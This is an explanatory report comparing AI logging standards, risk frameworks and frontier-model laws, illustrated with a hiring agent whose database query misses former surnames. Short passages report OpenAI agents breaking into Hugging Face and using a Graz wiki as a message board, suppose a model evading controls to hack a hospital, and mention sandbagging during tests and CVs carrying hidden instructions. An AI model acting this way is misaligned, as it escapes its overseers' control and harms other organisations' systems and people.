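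The documentation must also specify how the system handles failures. The draft gives the example of a log that runs out of memory, but doesn't prescribe a response. If each application produces 2 MB of log data, including the CV and everything the language model read and wrote, 12,000 applications a month would produce 24 GB and fill a 100 GB store in just over four months. If the software then overwrites the oldest entries, it destroys records that the Act requires the company to keep for at least six months. If it stops recording, the agent goes on rejecting people without a log. If it halts the agent, the records are safe, but the employer can't process applications until somebody adds storage. Halting is probably the best option for a hiring agent, since a day's delay does little harm, but it could be dangerous in a medical device.

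### What prEN 18229-1 adds

CEN's draft defines an event as a change of state or of circumstances, which covers almost anything. Its examples include changes in inputs, prediction accuracy, resource use, security status and data quality. This emphasis on change suits a machine that wears out or a model that drifts better than it suits a fault that was there from the start. If the agent has recommended men more often than women by six points since its first day, its performance has not changed. Each recommendation is still an event, so the log could contain evidence of the disparity, but the pattern itself would not stand out as an event.

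The general clause requires logging to serve the three purposes of Article 12, with the rules for remote biometric identification as a fourth item. Clause 5.5 then divides the events into five groups, known publicly only by the titles on the contents page of CEN's draft. They are:

- events that help to analyse hazardous situations relevant to a system "presenting a risk", a term from EU product law for risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable
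- other events that help to analyse hazardous situations affecting health, safety or fundamental rights
- events that indicate a potential substantial modification
- events for post-market monitoring
- events that support the deployer in monitoring the system

The border between the first two groups is unclear from their titles alone. Later in the same clause, a table summarises the events to log, and providers will probably use that page most.

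The terms used for hazards come from product safety and need some translation for hiring. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to it. In the example, the hazard is a query that searches only under the current surname. The hazardous situation arises when a woman applies whose work history is under a former surname. The harm is interference with her right not to suffer discrimination. Under a note in CEN's draft, such interference counts "irrespective of the rightsholder's awareness", so she has suffered harm even if she never learns why the agent turned her down.

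The provider must determine a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. It does this by checking the characteristics of the hazardous situations it has identified against a table of questions, each of which can add requirements. The first question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs long enough for the harm to be identified and attributed. The other questions are not in the free sample.

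That first row could matter a lot for hiring, because a wrongful rejection is arguably irreversible once somebody else has the job. If the software company estimates that it would take a year to recognise such a harm and trace it to the agent, it must keep the logs for a year, twice the Act's minimum. This test is more concrete than the Act's "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it still depends on the company's guess at how long an unknown fault would stay hidden, and a company that wants to keep less data has a reason to guess low.

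### How a risk assessment decides what gets logged

Both drafts make the selection of events depend on risk. Under ISO/IEC's draft, the provider must consider risk when it determines which events the system detects, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones it logs, so an event can be excluded at any of these three steps.

A risk assessment that the software company writes in 2027 might list the dangers that the agent invents qualifications, that a candidate hides instructions to the agent in a CV, and that an email goes to the wrong person. The company would then pick events to log for each danger. If nobody thought of former surnames, nobody would tell the software to distinguish an empty answer from a full one, and the fault would be excluded at the first point, before anyone had considered whether it was relevant. The traceability table would not catch the fault either,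 because it applies only to "identified" hazardous situations.

What gets logged depends on how the company words its hazards. If the hazard is "the agent misreads a graduation date", the company would log dates. If it is "the agent rejects a qualified candidate because it has wrong or missing information", the company would log all the information the agent had, including the empty answer. The second wording also covers faults the company did not foresee. Nothing in the public parts of either draft requires a provider to choose the broader wording, although this choice may affect the quality of the log more than any of the detailed clauses.

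The drafts deal with unforeseen events by having the list of events to log revised over time. ISO/IEC's introduction states that developers can't know in advance everything worth logging, and that the relevance of events shifts as users and conditions change. It leaves open whether AI systems can adjust their own logging or whether people must do it. CEN's draft has a subclause called "Continual reassessment of events to log", but only its title is public, so it isn't clear how often a provider must reassess the list or what must prompt a reassessment.

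Reassessment works only if there is evidence to learn from. Suppose the surname fault affects 300 women and 30 men a month, or 2.75% of applicants. If an engineer reads 100 randomly chosen traces each month, the chance that at least one contains the fault is about 94%. If the traces include the database's answers, the engineer should then notice an empty answer for a candidate with ten years of experience on her CV. Otherwise, something outside the log would have to prompt the reassessment, perhaps a complaint or the monthly comparison of men and women.

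Continual reassessment is a sensible requirement, but it also comes too late for the people already affected, so it improves later investigations more than the current one. If the company starts to log the answers on 1 March 2028, the 24,000 applications from January and February will still lack them. An engineer could run the old searches again, provided the log holds enough detail to repeat them and the database hasn't changed in the meantime.

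### An event list for the hiring agent

Neither draft contains a list for hiring systems, but the software company could plausibly draw up the following one from the public clauses and titles.

| Event | Basis in the drafts | What the entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| An application arrives | Operation: user request | Time, application number, the CV as received |
| The agent queries the database | Operation: use of stored data | The query and the full answer, even if empty |
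| The agent scores and ranks a candidate | Operation: outcome of a request | Score, recommendation, versions of the model and its instructions |
| An email goes out, or a check blocks it | Operation | Text, recipient, the approval it relied on |
| A recruiter approves or changes a recommendation | Human oversight | Who, when, the recommendation before and after |
| No approval within two working days | Expected change that does not occur | Application number, deadline, person responsible |
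| A CV contains hidden instructions to the agent | Automated monitoring: attack | The passage and what the agent did next |
| A CV is in a language the company never tested | Automated monitoring: input outside the domain | Language, score, whether a person reviewed it |
| The gap between men and women passes a set threshold | Automated monitoring: unwanted bias | Applicants and recommendations in each group |
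| The company or its supplier changes the language model | Potential substantial modification | Old and new versions, date, who approved the change |
| Logging fails or storage runs low | Anomaly in the logging component | Start and end of the gap, number of runs affected |

The second row was written with knowledge of the surname fault. A company that hadn't heard of the fault might well have written only "time of query, success or failure". A blunter rule would avoid the need for foresight by requiring a log of every answer that the agent receives from another program, whether or not anyone can name a hazard connected with it. ISO/IEC's draft warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. That objection is serious for a camera that produces a continuous stream of images, but weak for an agent that handles 400 applications a day and fills 24 GB a month.

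Privacy is the better objection to the blunter rule, because the log becomes a second copy of every applicant's CV and work history, including those of the 8,760 people a month whom the agent doesn't recommend. ISO/IEC's draft requires the organisation to identify its privacy requirements, and it lists de-identification, the removal of details that tie data to a person, as a step that logging can include. The obvious details to remove here are the names, but an engineer reading the log would then find it much harder to discover that the fault involves surnames.

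## What do voluntary risk frameworks ask for?

Several voluntary frameworks cover much the same topics as the EU AI Act. The best known in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and standards.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* lists 72 outcomes in four groups, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome describes something already in place, such as monitoring of the system in production. A companion Playbook suggests actions for achieving each outcome, and NIST lets organisations use "as many – or as few" of them as they like.

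### Measurement in NIST's framework

Under Measure 1.1, an organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has identified, starting with the most significant, and documents any risk it will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this group, also suggests justifying each omission, listing the metrics considered but not used, and defining acceptable limits for the system's performance.

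For the hiring agent, the employer's file might look like this:

| Property | Metric | Entry in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reading of CVs | Share of graduation years read correctly | Measured monthly on 200 CVs |
| Equal treatment of men and women | Gap in recommendation rates | Measured monthly on all applicants |
| Equal treatment by ethnic origin | Gap in recommendation rates | Not measured: the application form does not ask |
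| Good candidates not rejected | Share of rejected candidates who would pass an interview | Cannot be measured: nobody interviews them |

The last entry is wrong, because the employer could interview 100 rejected candidates chosen at random. If ten of them passed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 4.9% to 17.6%, or about 430 to 1,540 of the 8,760 people rejected that month. (Passing an interview is only a proxy for doing the job well.) The employer prefers not to pay for the interviews. Measure 1.1 doesn't stop it from writing "cannot", but anyone who reads the file can challenge the entry. Listing what goes unmeasured is probably the part of the framework most worth copying, and Articles 9, 15 and 72 of the AI Act contain no equally explicit duty to do so.

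Measure 1.3 calls for assessment by "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. The software company can therefore meet it using only staff from another team, though the Playbook suggests checking that assessors have enough independence and resources.

Measure 2.4 covers monitoring in production. The Playbook suggests comparing live results with pre-release results, setting alerts for differences, and checking outputs against ground truth as it becomes available. It mentions control limits, the bounds within which a metric should normally stay, but lets the organisation choose their width and the period.

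Those choices make a large difference. Suppose the agent recommended 27% of candidates in its tests, and the employer sets the limits at three standard errors on either side. On a day with 400 applicants, a share below 20.3% or above 33.7% would trigger an alert. Over a month with 12,000 applicants, the limits would be 25.8% and 28.2%. If a model update cut the true rate to 25%, the monthly check would almost certainly catch it, while the daily check would trigger an alert on about one day in 60. An alert might also mean only that weaker candidates applied that month. Little settled practice exists to guide these choices, and NIST (2026) describes validated methods for monitoring deployed systems as nascent.

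Neither check would reveal the surname fault, which was already present during the tests. The suggestions for Measure 2.11, on fairness, are more useful here. They include monitoring for bias beyond a set tolerance and deciding in advance what to do about it, according to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, which Winters and Fergusson (2023) wrote for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group.

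Under Measure 2.8, the same list suggests that organisations keep histories and audit logs that help people find sources of error, along with statistics on complaints and on how often users override the system. If recruiters reversed 12 of the agent's 12,000 recommendations in a month, the agent could be excellent, or the recruiters could be approving whatever it produces. Somebody would have to look at how the recruiters work to find out. Like Article 12 of the AI Act, the suggestions don't specify which fields a log should contain.

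### Override and monitoring plans

Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for using them. NIST's *Manage*, the matching Playbook chapter, suggests regularly reviewing the thresholds for using these mechanisms, preserving material for legal review, analysing the root cause, and setting criteria for returning the system to service.

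It also suggests planning a backup. If a recruiter needs five minutes per application, reviewing 400 applications a day takes about 33 hours, roughly a full working day for four people. An employer that let those four people go when it bought the agent can turn the agent off, but not for long.

Manage 4.1 calls for a post-deployment monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management. Under Measure 3.3, affected people should be able to report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation should use that feedback in its metrics. This goes further than the AI Act, which gives a rejected candidate no right to have her application reconsidered, but a company that ignores Manage 4.1 breaks no law.

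In July 2024, NIST published a separate profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), which attaches more specific actions to the framework's outcomes. The *Manage 4* page on the compliance site myctrl.tools lists 16 of these actions for monitoring and improvement after deployment, including collaboration with outside researchers and analysis of users' sentiment. Sentiment analysis suits a chatbot better than the hiring agent, whose users are recruiters and may like it simply because it saves them 33 hours of reading a day.

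### The revision of NIST's framework

The 2023 version is still current, but NIST is revising it, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The online reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists no announced timetable for a draft.

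The instruction clearly affects Govern 3, which is about workforce diversity. Its effect on Measure 2.11 is harder to predict. Bias is not on the list of things to remove, but a cautious drafter might still trim the suggestions to compare results by race and gender. The employer's monthly count of men and women is that kind of comparison.

NIST's vocabulary has also changed. Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified the day after the order, still lists the framework under its old name. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed updated incident response guidelines, monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future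 work.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but organisations can be certified to it. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. In March, CEN adopted it as a European standard, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). Unlike the citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal, this adoption does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

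Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how and when, and to keep evidence of the results. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals by objective and impartial auditors. Under clause 10.2, an organisation that finds a "nonconformity" must correct it, deal with the consequences, consider whether to remove the cause, and check that its action worked.

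A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, and the organisation writes many of the requirements itself. If the employer's procedure calls for an investigation when the gap between men and women exceeds eight points, a gap of six is not a nonconformity. Skipping the required March review is a nonconformity, even if the agent worked perfectly that month.

An annex adds a list of controls. Control A.6.2.6 requires operation to include at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to keep event logs at least while the system is in use, and to decide when else to keep them. Other standards, such as ISO/IEC 24970, cover what a log entry contains. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability.

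A certification auditor checks that the procedures meet the standard and uses a sample of records and interviews to check that staff follow them. For the hiring agent, the auditor might read the minutes of three monthly reviews, see that someone compared the gap with the eight-point limit each time, and find nothing wrong, even while the surname fault could be affecting 330 applicants a month. The certificate would still be accurate because it doesn't cover how well the agent treats applicants.

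To certify performance, an auditor would need a metric, a pass mark, test data and a fixed version of the agent. This is fairly easy when the task is reading graduation years. If the agent reads 149 randomly chosen CVs without a mistake, the auditor can be 95% confident that it reads at least 98% of such CVs correctly. But that result applies only to the version tested, so if the software company updates the agent every week, somebody has to check another 149 CVs every week. The agent's ranking is harder to certify because there is no known correct ranking to compare it with.

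A management-system certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly checks, and stays valid when the software is updated, which is a large part of its appeal for companies whose software changes constantly. It is decent evidence that the employer reviews the agent every month, but a customer or candidate who wants to know how the agent treats women should ask for the figures in those reviews.

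### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Its four parts cover limiting risks beforehand, keeping people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and responsible use by end users.

It is more concrete than NIST's framework. It asks organisations to restrict the tools and data an agent can reach, require human approval at set checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It also asks them to check that the approvals remain effective, since people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. In the example, the rejection email would be an obvious checkpoint.

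The framework also recommends testing both how an agent uses its tools and whether it completes the task, then releasing it gradually and monitoring it in use. Testing the database query with a candidate who had a former surname could have exposed the surname fault before release. Again, the framework sets no general pass marks.

### Why the frameworks set no figures

NIST deliberately sets no figure for how much risk an organisation may accept, because it considers this "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". It also warns that people can game or oversimplify measurements.

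If a framework capped the gap in recommendation rates at five points, the hiring agent would fail, because it recommended 30% of men and 24% of women. An agent for a very competitive post that recommended 3% of men and 1% of women would pass, although men were three times as likely to get an interview. The employer could also reduce the hiring agent's gap to five points by recommending 60 more women at random each month, without finding the surname fault.

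These are good arguments against a single figure for every use, but weaker ones against a figure for one use, such as a first sift of CVs, set by someone other than the company whose software is being tested. NIST's framework allows for such a figure, because it asks organisations to follow the risk criteria of their sector or profession where these exist, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves only where they don't. Then the company decides how much error is acceptable, and the people it wrongly turns away are the ones harmed.

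### Legal force in the United States

A voluntary framework gains legal force when a law refers to it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act used to be the standard example. It required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. It also offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and cured the violations they found.

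Colorado never implemented that act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, repealed and re-enacted the whole part of the state code that contained the old defence. Another law firm, Lathrop GPM, summarises the statute as a move away from risk management towards disclosure and consumer rights.

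If the hiring agent materially influences a rejection, the employer will have to send the candidate a notice that describes the agent's role in plain language and explains the candidate's rights, including the right to correct inaccurate personal data. A certificate or risk framework will be little help to an employer that doesn't send this notice. The software company will have to keep compliance records for three years, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

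The replacement is not yet in force either, and will start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The state was still drafting the detailed rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before the start date.

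Texas is now the better example. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and appears to be still in force. The act protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Substantial compliance is hard to define for a document that NIST wrote as voluntary suggestions. The defence would rarely matter for the hiring agent, because the act prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional, and nobody intended the surname fault.

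Courts and regulators can also use a framework as a benchmark for what a careful company would have done, even if no statute mentions it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* raises this possibility for NIST's draft profile on AI cybersecurity. The same could happen to the risk framework, and following Measure 1.1 could then hurt the employer. If it records that it chose not to measure how many good candidates it rejects, a rejected candidate could use that record as evidence in a lawsuit.

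## What do the rules for frontier models require?

The hiring agent uses a language model that the software company licenses from another firm. The duties for high-risk systems mostly don't apply to that firm, because they depend on a system's purpose and a general-purpose model has many. Separate rules cover developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. These rules are mainly meant to prevent disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and much less to protect job applicants.

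The main instruments are Article 55 of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines roughly as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact across the EU. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

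As with high-risk systems, the article leaves out most of the detail. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies it in a chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that providers can use it to show compliance. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has the Article 55 duties if its model carries systemic risk, but it must show compliance some other way.

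Signatories must assess four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the Code gives discrimination as an example. A language model that gives women's CVs lower scores probably wouldn't count, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models and much weaker ones can show the same bias.

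The evaluations must be reproducible and at least state of the art, and must minimise the risk that a model underperforms because it detects that it is being tested. The company puts the results in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

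The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs, the chance that five random samples include an example is only about 14%, compared with 95% for 100 samples. The AI Office can and should ask for more, because five samples show officials what a test looks like but are of little use for checking the result.

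Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Even with these exceptions, the Code is stricter than the rules for the hiring agent, whose provider can do all the testing itself.

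After release, signatories must keep gathering information about what the model can do and how it affects people. Samwald and colleagues list eleven methods, including user feedback, privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, and monitoring of hidden chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). Signatories must consider the list, but no single method on it is compulsory. They must, however, monitor the model inside their own products and give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than an assessed one are also exempt from this access requirement.

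The firm that provides the hiring agent's language model therefore has to monitor its own chatbot, but not the software company's agent. If the model keeps treating empty database results as evidence that an applicant lacks experience, the firm may find out only if the software company or someone else reports it.

The Code sets much the same deadlines for reporting serious incidents as Article 73 (two, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm), but adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

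Signatories must keep incident documentation for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten years after release. The chapter sets no minimum period for ordinary logs of use, although according to its recitals, information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company becomes aware of it. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days and learns of an attack after 45, the incident documentation it keeps for five years will lack the most important evidence.

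### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and exercises it through the AI Office. Cornelißen (2026) sets out the powers in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

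Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the Office. The Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. No fine or Article 93 order appears to have become public by early December.

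A Commission order could affect the hiring agent indirectly. If it restricted the agent's language model, the software company would have to switch to another at short notice. Cornelißen sensibly advises developers to write their software so that switching models only means changing a setting. The company would also have to repeat its tests, because the new model might rank candidates quite differently.

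### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Unlike an earlier Californian bill, SB 53 doesn't require a kill switch or a fixed set of tests (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

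They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger (Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which bring the act close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

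The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. This is useful because a developer may use a powerful model internally long before the public hears of it.

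Neither state requires an audit. A large developer in New York must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its transparency report must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could presumably meet the second requirement by saying so.

Without an audit, employees may be the only people who know that a company left a bad test result out of its report. SB 53 requires developers to maintain whistleblower channels and policies against retaliation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although members of the public can report incidents. In the EU, the Code mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, but the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool.

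New York's act doesn't give the state an express power to restrict or recall a dangerous model. The closest provision bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The fines are also very small for the largest companies. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

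### Federal pre-emption

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws but hasn't yet succeeded. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law.

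Congress has considered at least two drafts that would pre-empt state AI laws but add provisions those laws lack. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their draft would freeze state laws on AI development, probably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A Senate draft in September combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

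Neither draft appears to have become law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though they think a federal standard could follow.

### The instruments compared

| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
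|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What is measured | Dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and effects after release | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| By whom | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | The developer; outsiders optional | The developer; outsiders optional |
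| Regular reports | Framework and Model Report to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Public framework and transparency report; summaries on internal use to the state | Public framework and transparency report; summaries on internal use to the state |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
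| Correction an authority can order | Reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No recall power; fines | No recall power; fines |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose that at 5 pm on Friday 5 March 2027 a developer learns that its model evaded its controls and broke into a hospital's computers, and that a patient was injured as a result. If the danger has passed, the developer must report to New York by 5 pm on Monday, to the AI Office by Wednesday and to California by 20 March. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital, the AI Office's deadline could be Sunday.

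### What developers publish about models in use

Developers publish transparency reports at or before a model's release, so most of the evidence in them comes from tests. New York's act requires such a report to include the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. It doesn't require figures on how the model behaves once customers are using it.

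The public therefore learns about runtime behaviour mostly from what companies choose to disclose after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, operating outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. OpenAI has signed the Code, and Article 55 already applied at the time, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

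On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but wouldn't disclose when. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Without that date, outsiders can't check whether the company met its reporting deadline.

A disclosure like the one in July is good evidence that a model can break into another company's systems, but it does not show how often this happens. Two break-ins in ten million comparable runs would be serious, but two in 1,000 would be alarming and call for a different response. Neither the Code nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to publish the number of runs. The Code does require incident reports to include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, but those reports go to the authorities.

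New York might not have received a report of the Hugging Face break-in even if its act had been in force. Under the act, a critical safety incident must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most break-ins do far less harm than that. The Code, by contrast, covers any serious cybersecurity breach.

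### Who sets the thresholds

Developers mostly decide for themselves how dangerous a model must be before they add safeguards or hold it back. Under the Code, they define tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. They must add a safety margin and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it before going ahead, and withdraw or recall the model if necessary. California and New York require developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but don't set any themselves.

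These laws still require companies to keep their promises. New York can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about its compliance. But it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to add safeguards at "severe risk" than one that names a test and a score, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. New York's requirement to describe the thresholds "in detail" works against this.

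The main argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that the science is young. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and its new model completes 104, or 52%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 59%, so the test doesn't establish whether the model is above the threshold. More computing time or better instructions might also raise the score. A law that set the threshold at 50% would treat a rough measurement as precise, and the tasks might be obsolete within a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says California is starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

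The argument against this approach is that a developer can change its own threshold. After the 52% result, it could raise the threshold to 60%. New York requires it to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore change the threshold on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish both documents on 31 March, arguably having complied with its framework throughout. Its transparency report would summarise the risk assessment on the day of release, but the summary might not mention that the threshold had just changed. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls California's similar regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

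The Code gives more protection here. The developer must send the AI Office any changed framework, with a list of what changed and why, within five business days of its approval. The Office can then challenge the new threshold, and the Commission can block the model if it finds the risk unacceptable. This protection works only if the Office has enough expertise to disagree with the developer about a hacking test the developer designed.

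Because the science is uncertain, there is good reason to let developers revise their thresholds, but not the day before a release. A rule that a weaker threshold takes effect only 30 days after publication would allow honest revisions and give outsiders time to object. The twice-yearly audits in the House draft wouldn't solve this problem on their own. If auditors checked only whether a company had followed its own framework, a company that weakened its threshold just before a release would still pass.

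## What happened where audits and measured thresholds became binding?

Most of the duties described so far are too new to have a track record. The rules for medicine, banking and hiring in New York City are more specific or older, and their results are mixed.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. According to the city's summary, quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within a year of its use, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The auditor must be independent, and candidates must get their notice ten business days in advance, according to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents.

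Unlike the EU AI Act, the New York rules specify the metric, which is the impact ratio. It is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The hiring agent recommends 24% of women and 30% of men, so the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.80. The audit must report the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer in the example doesn't ask applicants about ethnic origin, so it would have to start asking or find suitable test data.

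For a competitive post, the impact ratio can reveal a disparity that a cap on the percentage-point gap would miss. Recommending 3% of men and 1% of women leaves a gap of only two points but gives a ratio of 0.33. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80, or four-fifths, as a sign of possible discrimination. The hiring agent's ratio is exactly 0.80, so one fewer recommendation for a woman would put it below the threshold.

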